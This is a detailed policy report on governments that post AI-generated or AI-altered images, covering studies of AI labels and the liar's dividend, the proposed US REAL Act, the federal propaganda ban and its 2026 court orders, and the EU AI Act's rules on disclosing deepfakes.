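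Wittenberg and colleagues used only misleading AI pictures, so they couldn't measure how labels affect other posts. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) tested this in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, with 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union. Each person judged whether the claims in 24 social media posts were true. Half the posts had AI-generated pictures and half had human-made ones, and half the claims in each set were true.

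A control group saw no labels, and a second group saw an "AI-Generated" label on every AI picture. For a third group, the researchers deliberately got a third of the labels wrong, leaving some AI pictures unlabelled and labelling some human-made ones.

The labels helped people reject false claims with AI pictures, raising the share they correctly rejected from 82.1% to 84.9%. But they made people less willing to believe true claims with AI pictures, and more willing to believe false claims with human-made pictures. The coefficients in the researchers' statistical model imply that, for a typical post, correct answers fell by roughly 5 percentage points in the first case and 3 in the second.

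Overall, people who saw labels were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones (average d′ of 0.41, compared with 0.47 in the control group), a difference that was barely statistically significant. They seem to have taken the label as a judgment of whether the claim was true, although it described only the picture. They also relied on the labels in the group where a third of them were wrong.

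Psychologists call the extra belief in unlabelled posts the implied truth effect. It is partly reasonable, because an unlabelled picture, like one without a watermark, is somewhat less likely to come from AI. But it is a mistake to conclude from this that the picture's caption is more likely to be true. For example, the misleadingly cut clip of the Hungarian politician Romulusz Ruszin-Szendi was genuine footage, so it would not have needed an AI label.

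Explaining the labelling policy may not solve this. According to *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026), earlier research on credibility warnings found that the effect persisted after researchers explained the policy to participants.

The effect does not appear in every study. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, found that labels made people doubt headlines even when they were true or human-written, but Höltervennhoff and colleagues note that the labels did not make unlabelled headlines more believable. Pictures may work differently from text. If they do, platforms that label a minority of AI pictures, as Instagram did in Indicator's test, could make the ones they miss more convincing.

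In Höltervennhoff and colleagues' survey, 75.7% of those who had seen labels still wanted them on real platforms, but they did not fully trust the labels. Even in the group whose labels were all correct, two-thirds thought they had noticed unlabeled AI pictures.

### Doubts about genuine material

The measured effects of deepfakes vary with what researchers ask, and they are narrower than many experts' warnings that deepfakes will destroy trust in all video, in news and in institutions. *Can deepfakes manipulate us?*, a review of the research, describes an abundance of literature that speculates about such harms.

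The clearest evidence that general warnings do damage comes from the genuine version of the John Carter video. A general reminder that deepfakes exist lowered the average guilt rating from 2.18 to 1.49, an effect of 0.60 standard deviations, but people who read it were no more likely to say that the video was a deepfake. They seem to have trusted the evidence less without deciding that it was false. Clark and Lewandowsky recommend not using general warnings at all.

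When the researchers falsely told people that the genuine video was a deepfake, 66% still concluded from it that Carter was guilty, compared with 90% of people who had no warning. An official who falsely labels an opponent's real footage as AI-generated could therefore persuade some viewers.

Doubt can also spread to whatever accompanies a fake. Spearing and colleagues' warning was only about the witness's video, but people who read it also found the voiceover about the witness less reliable.

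Trust in the media as a whole has been harder to change. In *The Liar’s Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) showed people politicians who dismissed real scandals as fake, then asked about their trust in the media. The false claims had no significant effect on that trust compared with silence from the politician. But only 23% to 33% of the people who saw no such claim trusted the media, so trust had limited room to fall.

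In Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, people who wrongly thought a genuine video was fake also tended to trust the media less. The correlation was weak (r = −0.20), and the causation could run in either direction, because people who already distrust the media may be quicker to call a video fake.

These results don't refute the warnings. Participants saw one video or one denial, while people who follow politics may see hundreds of synthetic posts over several years. A slow loss of trust would not show up in an eight-minute questionnaire. The two studies also measured trust in the media but not trust in government, which one would expect to suffer if a government published the fakes.

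### The liar's dividend

The law scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for the benefit a person gains by calling genuine evidence fake. Schiff and colleagues were the first to test it experimentally, with more than 15,000 Americans in five studies in 2021 and 2022. Participants read about or watched a real offensive remark by one of four former politicians. Some then saw no response, while others read a made-up statement in which the politician called the story fake.

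One version of the statement stressed how hard it is to know what is true these days, and the other blamed political opponents. Among people who read about the scandal in text, the first version raised support for the politician by 0.17 standard deviations on average and the second by 0.21. In the first study, about 44% of people who saw no response said they would not support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of people who read a denial. The denials also won over some supporters of the opposing party.

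The denials mostly failed against video, with no significant gain in support in three of the four comparisons. In the fourth, from November 2022, just after the midterm elections, the version that blamed opponents raised support by 0.14 standard deviations. By then only 8% of participants had never heard of deepfakes, compared with 22% in early 2021. Brookings' *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes and actual deepfakes* warns that false claims might become more effective as awareness grows.

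Politicians denied true stories long before they could blame AI, so it isn't clear how much of the dividend depends on it. In another of the studies, calling a story misinformation earned slightly more support than just denying it, but the difference could have been due to chance.

A small German experiment did find a liar's dividend for video, a benefit to politicians who dismiss genuine footage as fake. In early 2024, Grohmann and colleagues showed 182 people, mostly students, a genuine clip of one of two American state politicians slurring their speech, and asked them to imagine seeing it with a claim that the speaker was drunk. Participants then read an invented statement in which the politician either apologised or called the clip a deepfake. On a seven-point scale of leadership ability, the two politicians scored 4.39 and 4.07 when they called it a deepfake, and 2.97 and 3.01 when they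 apologised.

That is a large difference, but the choice of comparison makes the lie look more effective. An apology confirms that the politician was drunk at work, while silence neither confirms nor denies it. Schiff and colleagues compared their video denials with silence, so the two studies don't contradict each other.

The German study also suggests that the lie worked mainly by some means other than convincing people that the clip was fake. People who read the deepfake claim rated the clip as more likely to be manipulated, but the researchers estimate that this accounted for only 0.20 of the 1.22-point difference in leadership scores, or about a sixth. Much of the rest may be due to confession lowering the scores.

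Fact-checking may cancel the dividend. In one of Schiff and colleagues' studies, a correction after the politician's false claim removed the gain in support, though that gain was already small, at about 0.08 standard deviations.

### The bags from the White House window

On 1 September 2025, a video of objects falling from an upper window of the White House spread online. TIME described a person in white trousers putting one foot on the sill and tossing down what looked like a black plastic bag. Someone later threw out something long and white. The White House told reporters the next day that a contractor had been doing regular maintenance while the president was away.

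Hours later a Fox News reporter showed the video to Trump, who said it was "probably AI-generated". According to Smith (2025), in *Trump says the video of garbage bags*, he argued that the windows are bulletproof, weigh about 600 pounds each and cannot open. Newsday reported that he called fake videos one of the downsides of AI, then added, "If something happens that’s really bad, maybe I’ll have to just blame AI." The White House did not answer a question about why he and his staff disagreed. (Smith's article for Fortune, which the magazine says it drafted with the help of generative AI, has a shorter version of the remark that sounds more like general advice.)

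Trump may have believed what he said about the windows, which would make it a mistake rather than a lie. Very little was at stake either way. His remark about blaming AI may have been a joke, but it accurately describes the liar's dividend, and he is in a position to benefit from it.

He probably gained little this time. His own staff had already confirmed that the video was real, and in Schiff and colleagues' experiments, casting general doubt on a video did not raise support for the politician. The same answer could work better with footage that only an opponent or a bystander could vouch for.

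Officials who publish fakes may also make it easier for other people to dismiss real footage as fake. If the White House released a genuine video of a crime, the defendant's lawyer could point to the altered arrest photograph and fairly ask why anyone should believe the video. An official's own supporters can also reject genuine posts. In January 2021, Trump conceded the election in a real video, and some of his supporters suggested it was a deepfake.

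### When the sender is a government

Studies of anonymous posts can't show how people would respond to a label on a president's post. Höltervennhoff and colleagues blurred the account names so they wouldn't influence anyone. The warning in the John Carter experiments appeared to come from the social media platform. If a platform put the same warning on a president's video, supporters might see it as an attack by a hostile company and trust the video more.

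A label from the government could have the opposite effect, because people tend to believe an admission that goes against the speaker's own interest. Clark and Lewandowsky suggest testing warnings from different sources, including governments, police and independent fact-checkers. A sensible experiment would show supporters and opponents the same official video with a label from its publisher, a label from the platform or no label.

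Research on news organisations is a rough guide to how people might react when a public body discloses its use of AI. *Unspectacular Feed* cites work by Li and Lu in which generated news images lowered trust in the organisation compared with photographs. People responded better when the organisation said it had used AI to protect someone's privacy than when it said it wanted to save money or gave only a disclaimer. Ukraine said Victoria Shi would save time and money, which this evidence suggests was not the most appealing reason it could have given. But people may not hold a consular notice to the same standards as a news photograph.

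Mixing genuine and synthetic posts in an official feed may itself cause distrust. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* describes an experiment by Maurice Jakesch and colleagues with Airbnb hosts' profiles, all written by humans. Telling people that AI had written a profile lowered their trust in it only when they thought the profiles were a mixture of human and AI writing. If the same is true of pictures, a ministry could lose less trust by putting synthetic posts on a separate account, much as Ukraine kept Shi's role separate from its human spokesperson's.

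Political loyalty may matter more than any label. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) examined replies to a recording that an Israeli news presenter posted on X in March 2024. In it, Sudan's military leader, General Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, seemed to order soldiers to occupy civilians' homes. The Sudanese outlet Beam Reports found that the recording was AI-generated. Most commenters distrusted the post, but only 10.3% of the comments mentioned AI. People mainly judged the recording by who had posted it and whether it fitted their politics. Some accepted it as real but argued that the general's words had an innocent explanation.

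## United States law and the proposed labelling Act

Federal law does not require American officials to label the AI images and videos they post. The *Responsible and Ethical AI Labeling Act* (2025), a bill known as the REAL Act or H.R. 6571, would require the executive branch to do so. Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, and Pete Sessions, a Texas Republican, introduced it in the House of Representatives on 10 December 2025, six weeks before the White House posted the altered arrest photograph. In a press release, *Foster, Sessions Introduce Bipartisan Bill Requiring Government Agencies to Label Content* (2025), Foster said the country needed clear guidelines so that officials did not use AI in ways that "could purposefully or inadvertently mislead the American public".

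### What the bill would require

The bill would bind the president, the vice president and every officer or employee of a federal agency, including the Executive Office of the President, where the White House staff work. It takes its definition of "agency" from an older statute, which excludes Congress, the courts and military authorities in the field in wartime. The bill might therefore not apply to a commander in the Gulf.

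Under the proposed Act, these officials could "publish, disseminate, or otherwise release" content created or manipulated by generative AI only if it carried a disclaimer. Reposting would presumably count as dissemination. If so, Vice President Vance would have needed a disclaimer when he reposted the arrest photograph, and President Trump would need one whenever he shared a supporter's AI video about government business.

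The disclaimer would have to be prominent and in plain language. It would state that generative AI had created or manipulated the content, and briefly explain how and with what technology or method. Explaining how the content was manipulated is most valuable for an altered photograph, because it could show viewers which detail is false. Explaining the technology honestly could be impossible, since someone who reshares a clip from TikTok often doesn't know what software made it.

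The duty would not apply to:

- communications that officials do not intend for the public
- content made for a classified purpose, if the agency keeps a compliant summary to go with any unclassified version
- basic graphics and minor adjustments, such as cropping or a text overlay, that do not materially alter the meaning, provided that nothing else in the content comes from generative AI
- routine text drafted with AI, if agency staff review it before publication
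- posts on a personal, non-government account that have nothing to do with the person's official duties

The bill's exemption for AI content reviewed by agency staff covers only text, although FedScoop's *Bipartisan House bill asks agencies to label AI-generated content* reported that it covers AI content in general. Someone at the White House presumably looked at the sobbing picture before posting it, but under the bill that would not have excused the missing label.

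An agency's lawyers could argue that some AI-generated or AI-sharpened pictures don't need a label, because the definition of generative AI covers systems that create or modify content "non-deterministically", meaning that the same input can give different results. Image generators normally give different results because they start from random noise, but a generator will usually produce the same picture again if the user fixes the starting noise. Many sharpening tools give the same result every time, although they too invent detail.

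### Applying it to real posts

| Post | Label needed? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Arrest photograph, White House account | Yes, if the editor used generative AI | No exception fits |
| The same photograph with tears painted by hand | No | The bill covers only generative AI |
| Kharg Island video, Trump's account | Yes | Military action is part of a president's duties |
| Trump as pope, White House account | Yes | Satire is not an exception |
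| Trump as pope, Trump's own account | Arguable | Personal account, no obvious link to official duties |
| Sharpened picture of the Pretti shooting, Senator Durbin | No | Congress is not an agency |
| Newsom on Mount Rushmore | No | A governor is not a federal official |

An investigator would have to establish which software the editor used on the arrest photograph, and outside experts could not do this. The bill therefore makes the duty depend on a fact that perhaps only the publisher knows. The duty should not depend on the software anyway, since Nekima Levy Armstrong was no better off if a staff member drew the tears with an ordinary digital brush.

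The Kharg video is a more straightforward case. Trump's lawyers might call the Truth Social account he posted it on personal, but that would not be enough, because the exception also requires the content to be unrelated to official duties. A president's announcement that an Iranian island is "being blown to smithereens" is related to his duties.

The bill would also cover pictures described as memes, so the White House would have to label the pictures of the Jedi costume and of Elizabeth Warren weeping.

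Trump's account and the White House's both posted the picture of him as pope. The bill might require a label only on the White House's copy, because it has an exception for personal accounts. But that exception refers to the duties of "the officer or employee", and the bill lists the president separately from officers and employees, so read strictly, the exception might not cover a president. This is probably a drafting error that the sponsors could fix with a one-line change.

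The bill also makes no exception for officials who do not know how AI has changed an image. A federal agent who asked a chatbot to add a badge to a photograph of seized drugs, as the police officer in Westbrook did, would break the law even without knowing that the rest of the picture had changed. The exception for minor adjustments would not apply, because the AI would also have redrawn the packaging.

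### Who could make a president comply

The duty to label would begin 90 days after the bill became law, but the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees agencies for the president, would have 180 days to write the detailed rules on wording, size and placement. If a president signed the bill on 1 March, officials would have to start labelling on 30 May but might not have those rules until 28 August. Agencies could put a plain sentence under each picture in the meantime. The main problem is that anyone who failed to label during the gap could blame the missing rules.

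The president, the vice president and each agency head would also have to publish an audit of their own compliance within 180 days, and then every year.

If any of them found a violation, or if the Comptroller General did (who heads the Government Accountability Office, or GAO, which audits the executive branch for Congress), the office responsible would have to act. It would have to retract the content as far as possible, then admit that the post broke the law, describe what led to it and, where appropriate, send a corrected version to the same audience. This requirement is the best part of the bill. The Westbrook police took most of these steps voluntarily, whereas the White House answered questions about the arrest photograph with a slogan.

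After a formal finding against an individual, the president or agency head would have 30 days to send OMB and Congress a plan for complying in future. If they sent no plan, or if the violations continued, the Comptroller General would review the office's procedures and order corrective action within 30 days of "the violation". If "the violation" means the original post, the deadline would often pass before the review could begin.

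Employees could be disciplined under the ordinary civil service rules, including by suspension or removal, and contractors could lose their contracts. These penalties would not apply to a president, who has no employer. The bill contains no fines, criminal penalties or express right for members of the public to sue. The OMB director, who would write the rules and receive the plans, works for the president.

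The Comptroller General's power to order corrections might not survive a court challenge. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court held that Congress could not give executive powers to the Comptroller General, because Congress can remove that officer. A White House challenging an order to take down a video would cite the case.

The main sanction against a president would be an official finding that he had broken the law. Congress could follow it with hearings, budget cuts or, in theory, impeachment. A president who is proud of his posts might not mind the finding. The bill would probably have more effect on the thousands of lower-ranking press officers, who have careers to protect and agency lawyers to answer to, and on the staff who run the president's accounts.

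### Where the bill stands

The bill has not become law. Modern Action's *Contact Congress about H.R. 6571* lists no action after the bill's referral to the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform on the day Foster introduced it. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), a law firm's selective list, showed only one enacted AI law at the start of August, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which deals with intimate images published without consent. If Congress does not pass the REAL Act before the current session ends on 3 January 2027, the bill will lapse and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

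Congress has shown more interest in labels for the general public. Labelling provisions led by Representative Valerie Foushee advanced in the House in June 2026, according to the Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee (2026), which said they would protect consumers and creative workers. That month, Senators Brian Schatz, John Curtis and Mark Warner introduced the *AI Labeling Act of 2026* (2026), which went to the Senate commerce committee.

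### The ban on publicity and propaganda

Since 1951, Congress has barred agencies from spending federal money on publicity or propaganda, as Protect Democracy's *There Are No Federal Funds for Propaganda* (2026) explains. Congress renews the ban in its spending laws, currently in Section 718 of the act that funds financial services and general government. Officials who break the ban may also break the Antideficiency Act, with consequences ranging from removal to criminal penalties.

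The law doesn't define propaganda, but GAO has long applied the ban to self-promotion by agencies and officials, to purely partisan material, and to covert propaganda, in which an agency hides that it is the source.

The best-known rulings on covert propaganda concern videos. In 2004 the Department of Health and Human Services sent television stations ready-made reports about a new Medicare law. A narrator signed off like a reporter, and stations could broadcast the reports without telling viewers that the government had produced them. GAO ruled in May 2004 that this was covert propaganda, and reached a similar conclusion about the White House drug policy office's videos in January 2005. The Justice Department disagreed, concluding in *Expenditure of Appropriated Funds for Informational Video News Releases* (2004) that the Medicare videos were informational and did not break the ban.

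Congress largely took GAO's side in 2005, when it required agencies' ready-made news stories to state clearly that the government had prepared or paid for them. American law therefore has a precedent for compulsory labels on official video. The REAL Act relies on GAO to find violations, but the executive branch could reject those findings, as it has done before.

These rulings do little about the arrest photograph or the Kharg video. The Medicare videos hid their source, whereas the White House openly posted the photograph and Trump openly posted the video. The ban on self-promotion seems more relevant to pictures of Trump in a crown, but GAO gives officials plenty of room to promote their own policies, and resharing a supporter's picture takes someone in government only a few seconds.

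### The October 2026 orders

Two judges applied the ban to a much more expensive campaign shortly before the midterm elections. In September the Department of Homeland Security began paying for television advertisements that praised Trump. *Judge wastes no time putting emergency stop to Trump's 'propaganda' ad buys* (Naham, 2026) quotes a complaint alleging that OMB moved $20 million into a category for commemorative events about border security, and that the department signed a $20 million advertising contract the next day. Congress had created the category for purposes such as honouring officers who died on duty.

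The reports on these advertisements do not mention synthetic media. *DHS spends $20M in taxpayer funds on ad campaign promoting Trump administration* (Miller, 2026) describes clips of Trump speaking, night views of Mount Rushmore and a spot that resembles one of Trump's own black-and-white videos. The advertisements also stated that the US government had paid for them, so they were not covert.

Common Cause, a watchdog group, sued the Department of Homeland Security in New York on 7 October, along with union groups and a candidate for Alabama's state senate. By the plaintiffs' count, the advertisements had run 13,972 times at an estimated cost of $12.6 million (Free Speech Center, *Common Cause v. Department of Homeland Security*, 2026). On 11 October, Judge Jennifer Rochon ordered the department to stop running them. The department had already announced that it would stop, but Rochon ruled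 that this promise did not make the case moot (Hutzler, *Trump’s taxpayer-funded propaganda ads halted by federal judge*, 2026). The next day, the plaintiffs filed a notice that the advertisements were still running (Lynch, *Common Cause v. Department of Homeland Security*, 2026).

A judge in Washington also blocked the television campaign on 28 October, in a suit brought by the Democratic National Committee. The judge found that the party would probably win its claim under the propaganda ban, according to Law360's *DC Judge Finds Trump Ads Likely Broke Propaganda Ban*.

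The most important order for social media came two days later. Common Cause argued that the administration had moved its campaign online, using money from the Executive Office of the President for videos on government accounts. It asked Rochon to order more than a dozen of them removed. *Biden-appointed judge blocks Trump ads days before midterms* (Mollman, 2026) reports that she ordered the government to take down three and left the rest. In one, Trump told viewers from the Oval Office that they would each have $5,000 if the Republicans won and that there would be an economic depression if the Democrats did. Another attacked Democrats by name over a tax vote, and the third urged voters to avoid candidates aligned with socialism.

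The White House called the order lawless and the videos patriotic. It had defended the earlier advertisements as public service announcements and pointed to publicly funded messages under previous presidents. Vance argued that governments have always spent money telling people what they are doing. Rochon accepted part of this argument, noting that GAO allows the president's office to explain and justify its policies and answer critics. She thought the government might win on many of the videos she left up.

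Rochon's order shows that the propaganda ban can apply to a video on a government's social media account. But she was testing for partisanship, not accuracy. A genuine recording of Trump failed because he asked people to support a party, while a fake video of an American attack on Iran would probably pass because it asks for no votes. Among the AI posts, the video of Hakeem Jeffries in a sombrero comes closer to failing because it ridiculed named Democrats. But Trump posted it more than a year before the midterms, and a court would want to know whether public money paid for it.

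On 25 November Judge Loren AliKhan refused to extend the Washington ban, ruling that the elections had "come and gone" and that the Democrats had not shown a risk of irreparable harm to future elections. Dixon (2026), in *Democrats Lose Bid to Block Taxpayer-Funded Pro-Trump Ads*, reported that the New York court had ruled similarly a few days earlier.

News outlets disagreed about a footnote in AliKhan's ruling. Raw Story's *'Doubtful' judge buries a bombshell in ruling on Trump's government-funded ads* (2026) described it as a warning that the White House would probably lose in the end, while the Inquisitr reported the opposite. Raw Story's version fits better with the October order in the same case, but neither court has made a final ruling on whether the campaign was legal.

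The court acted in four days, which is quick, but the advertisements had already run for more than two weeks. Most people who see an official AI post see it within hours of its publication.

### Congress, a withdrawn federal plan and the states

The House of Representatives has had guidance on deepfakes for its own members since January 2020, when the House Ethics Committee warned that members and staff who post deepfakes or other distorted recordings to mislead the public may break the House's code of conduct. The committee accepted that parody and satire are part of public debate, and told members and staff to make reasonable efforts to check material before they post it.

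This guidance is better aimed than the REAL Act in one respect, because it depends on an intention to mislead and covers distortions made with any tool, including tears painted by hand. But it asks members of the House to judge one another, and it does not apply to senators such as Durbin, whose staff displayed the sharpened picture from Minneapolis without realising it was edited and would have benefited from the advice to check.

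The executive branch nearly had its own policy. In October 2023, President Joe Biden issued an executive order on AI that required the Commerce Department to study ways to authenticate genuine content and label synthetic content. OMB was then to give agencies guidance on doing both for the material they publish. Commerce's standards institute published its report on the techniques in November 2024. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before OMB's guidance was due.

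The plan would have helped people recognise a forged government document or a fake video of an official. It would have helped less with a false picture posted by a real government account, unless the guidance had also required agencies to label their own AI edits.

California has a narrower law, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in 2024. A state agency that uses generative AI to communicate directly with people about government services and benefits must tell them so and explain how to reach a human employee. A chatbot that answers questions about unemployment payments needs the notice, but an AI-generated image of Newsom's face on Mount Rushmore doesn't, because it isn't a message to anyone about a service.

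By June 2026 more than 30 states had passed laws on AI-generated media in political advertising, most often requiring a disclaimer, according to *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026). Federal law had no equivalent. These laws matter for campaign accounts, but an agency's post about an arrest or a war is not usually a political advertisement. States also have little power to regulate how the federal government carries out its work, so a state label law probably could not bind the White House press office even if its wording covered the office's posts.

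### Remedies for the person in the picture

Levy Armstrong could argue that the altered photograph damaged her reputation, her chance of a fair trial, or both. No court appears to have ruled on the photograph, so the best guide to either argument is how courts have handled similar cases.

To win a defamation claim, she would probably have to prove, as a prominent activist, that the publisher knew the picture was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. That is normally very hard, but whoever added the tears knew that they were not there before. She would have more trouble showing that the tears were defamatory, because crying during an arrest is not shameful. The text on the picture, which accused her of "orchestrating church riots", is a more natural basis for a claim. Some states let people sue over a false but not quite defamatory portrayal, called false light, but Minnesota's Supreme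 Court declined to recognise that claim in *Lake v. Wal-Mart Stores* (1998).

The larger obstacle is that the publisher was the government. The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people sue the United States for many kinds of injury, but not for libel or slander. If federal employees defame someone in the course of their work, another federal law makes the United States the defendant instead, and the exclusion then bars the claim. A staff member who posted the picture as part of the job would therefore be better protected than a private citizen who did the same. A president has complete immunity from damages for official acts under *Nixon v. Fitzgerald* (1982).

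The Constitution offers little more. In *Paul v. Davis* (1976), police had given shopkeepers a flyer of "active shoplifters" that included a photograph of a man no court had convicted. The Supreme Court held that damage to his reputation alone did not violate his right to due process. The photograph was real, but the Court's reasoning did not depend on that.

Defence lawyers disagreed about how much the picture could matter at trial. Jeffrey Lichtman told The Intercept that some people might take the weakness and fear in the altered face as a sign of guilt. He said he would try to use the picture as evidence of a political prosecution. Ron Kuby, a civil rights lawyer, did not expect a judge to dismiss the charges or impose a "meaningful sanction", though he would work to stop it happening again.

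Kuby's prediction fits the way courts treat publicity. Judges usually question jurors about what they have seen, and sometimes move the trial. In *Skilling v. United States* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld the Houston trial of an executive of Enron, the collapsed energy company, despite years of hostile local coverage, largely because the judge had screened the jurors. Lichtman's approach may be more promising because it uses the picture to show what the government wanted, which does not require proof that the picture influenced a juror. But courts demand strong evidence before they accept that a prosecution is political.

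Under Justice Department rules, staff should not release photographs of a defendant unless doing so serves a law enforcement purpose, and should not help the press photograph people in custody. By that standard, even the genuine picture was questionable. But the rules do not bind the Department of Homeland Security or the White House. Kristi Noem posted the genuine picture as secretary of homeland security, and the White House posted the altered one.

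The REAL Act would give the person in the picture an official admission that it was altered, which she could show to a judge, a jury or an employer. She would have no right to compensation under the Act.

### The case against mandatory labels

The most practical objection is that labels do too little to justify the work. FedScoop raised this doubt, citing Stanford research in which AI labels did not make policy messages significantly less persuasive. The objection is strongest for cartoons, because viewers could see that the sombrero video was AI-generated without a label.

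The bill would also produce many useless labels. A parks agency that used AI to remove a litter bin from a photograph of a lake might need the same three-part disclaimer as a president who used AI to depict a bombing that never happened. Modern Action points out that the labels, audits and correction plans could add work for agencies that use AI often. If people keep seeing disclaimers on trivial edits, they may stop reading them and miss the ones on serious fabrications.

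Satirists have a different objection, that a label can ruin a joke. Christopher Kohls, who parodied a Kamala Harris campaign video, challenged a California law on election deepfakes that required labels even on parody. In 2024 a federal judge, John Mendez, found that the required label would have filled Kohls's entire screen, and in 2025 he struck the law down under the First Amendment.

That argument is much weaker when the satirist is the government. The First Amendment protects citizens from the state, and the Supreme Court held in *Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006) that public employees do not speak as citizens when they speak as part of their jobs. A press officer who runs the White House's X account therefore has no personal right to post an unlabelled AI image of a Jedi. A president could make the more serious argument that Congress may not dictate how the head of another branch addresses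 the public. But Congress would be requiring only a sentence of accurate information, and the president could still post any picture he liked.

That freedom leads to the opposite objection, that the bill permits too much. The White House could have complied fully by posting the sobbing photograph with a small, truthful note about AI. It would still have mocked Levy Armstrong on the day of her arrest, and anyone who received the picture as a screenshot with the note cropped out would still have been deceived.

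A rule could instead forbid officials to publish realistic pictures or recordings that show real people or events falsely, whatever tool they used. It would allow the crown and the litter bin but prohibit the hand-painted tears. Such a rule would be harder to write because it would have to define what looks realistic and what counts as false, and officials would dispute both. The REAL Act avoids those disputes because its only test is whether generative AI was used. The agency can answer that in a minute for most official posts, which is an advantage in a law that depends so heavily on officials policing themselves.

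## Disclosure rules and government communication codes outside the United States

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required people and organisations that use AI professionally, including public authorities, to disclose the deepfakes they make with it. The duty falls on whoever used the AI, so an official who only shares someone else's deepfake does not have to label it. The US Congress has not passed a law of this kind. Britain has no such law either, though its government's internal policy on AI is in some ways stricter.

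EU lawmakers amended the AI Act just before the duty to label deepfakes took effect. The amending regulation came into force on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, and postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems but not the labelling duty. Companies with generators already on the market had until 2 December to add machine-readable marks such as watermarks, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, but publishers got no extra time.

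Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), deepfakes made before 2 August need no label. This exempts all the videos from Hungary's election campaign. AI-written text from before that date needs a label if someone publishes it afterwards, but the guidelines have no matching rule for pictures. A ministry could therefore try to excuse an unlabelled deepfake by saying it made the picture in July. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the AI Act means.

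### What counts as a deepfake in EU law

EU law defines a deepfake as AI-generated or AI-altered images, audio or video that resemble existing people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic or truthful. The European Commission interprets "existing" to include anything that could plausibly exist, so an image of an invented crowd in a realistic street can be a deepfake, but an image of a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower cannot.

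Publishers must consider everyone they can expect to see the picture, including children, elderly people and others who know little about AI. A picture may need a label even if it would fool only those viewers. Zach Henry's point that grandparents might not understand the White House's meme would therefore be a reason to label it in Europe.

The rule applies whatever the publisher intended, so a European police force that made the Westbrook department's mistake with a drugs photograph could break it. Small edits such as colour correction, noise reduction or removing a passer-by usually fall outside the definition, but the Commission judges them by their effect on what viewers believe. Using AI to clean up a grainy picture of a ribbon-cutting would probably be exempt, but the same edit to a picture of a disputed police shooting might not be.

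### Satire and text

The duty is lighter for a deepfake in a work that is evidently artistic, satirical or fictional. The publisher must still disclose the use of AI, but can do so without spoiling the work. The European Commission gives the example of an altered picture that places a politician in a scene clearly meant to mock that politician's policies.

The word "evidently" excludes any picture whose nature might be unclear to its audience, so a government could not get the lighter treatment by calling a realistic picture a meme after people complained. If a deepfake both informs and entertains, the ordinary rule applies. A European regulator could therefore reasonably demand the ordinary label on the sombrero video of Hakeem Jeffries, because the video makes a claim about healthcare.

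Publishers must also label AI-written text that informs the public about matters of public interest. This will rarely affect a ministry, because the duty does not apply if a person has reviewed the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it. The Commission's examples include public safety warnings that an official approves before they go out. The review must cover the facts, not just the spelling.

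Pictures have no such exception. A minister's whole press office could review and approve a deepfake, and it would still need a label.

The labelling requirement has an exception for uses that the law authorises to detect, prevent, investigate or prosecute crime. Police who had legal authority to use a fake video in a sting operation would not have to label it. The exception would not cover publicity about a successful drugs raid, since the investigation does not depend on it.

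### What the label looks like

The European Commission's *Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* (2026) describes a label that would satisfy the EU AI Act. Independent experts drafted the code, and publishers can choose whether to sign it. Regulators will check signatories mainly against the code, while non-signatories must show that their own methods are adequate.

The label consists mainly of the letters "AI". It must be on the picture, or appear to be, and viewers must be able to notice it without clicking anything. The top right corner is one suggested place. On a video, the label should appear at the start, after any interruption and, where possible, at regular intervals, because people may join late or see only a clip. For a satirical work, the label can go beside the work or in its description.

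Some of the disclosures in Hungary's campaign would have failed these tests, including the "MI-infó" tag, which did not appear in browsers. Viktor Orbán's caption on his video of Ursula von der Leyen might be acceptable for satire, but the advertisement that ran without the caption would not be.

The code encourages publishers to state whether AI "generated" or "modified" the content and what changed, such as a face. In user tests across several EU countries, icons with a word such as "modified" were significantly more noticeable and clearer. Disappointingly, this information is optional, whereas the American REAL Act would require at least a brief explanation.

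Signatories also accept that the label discloses AI's role and does not indicate whether the content is trustworthy. The distinction is sensible, but Höltervennhoff and colleagues' experiment suggests that viewers may not make it.

### How far the EU rule binds officials

The EU AI Act calls a person or organization that uses an AI system under its own authority a "deployer". A ministry is the deployer when its staff make a deepfake, and the European Commission does not treat the individual employees as separate deployers. The ministry also remains responsible for freelancers who work under its control. If it orders a video from an agency and leaves the decisions about AI to the agency, the disclosure duty moves to the agency.

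An office-holder's personal page is harder to classify. The EU AI Act exempts people who use AI for a "purely personal, non-professional activity", but the Commission interprets professional activity to include any occupation. A minister who posts a deepfake of a political rival would struggle to call it purely personal, because politics is the minister's job.

The two Dutch members of parliament who reportedly ran a secret Facebook page would have had a slightly better argument, since nothing on the page connected it to their work. They would probably still have lost, because attacking the leader of another party is a normal part of a politician's job, even when they do it anonymously. In any case, the label would have told viewers that AI made the pictures, but not who was publishing them.

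The largest gap in Article 50 is resharing, because someone who only passes on content that others made is not a deployer. If a supporter makes a realistic video of a bombing as a hobby and a minister reposts it, neither has to label it. Many of President Trump's AI posts seem to have reached his account in roughly this way. An organised group, such as the Fidesz proxy that made the von der Leyen video, would have to label its own work, but an official who wanted an unlabelled deepfake could look for one made by an amateur.

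The European Commission encourages people who share AI-generated images and video to keep any existing label. Under the Digital Services Act, very large platforms must separately reduce risks, and one measure they can use is to mark deceptive images prominently. Those markings can apply to content made with any tool, so they could cover a photograph on which somebody painted tears by hand. The platform, not the official, would be responsible for adding them.

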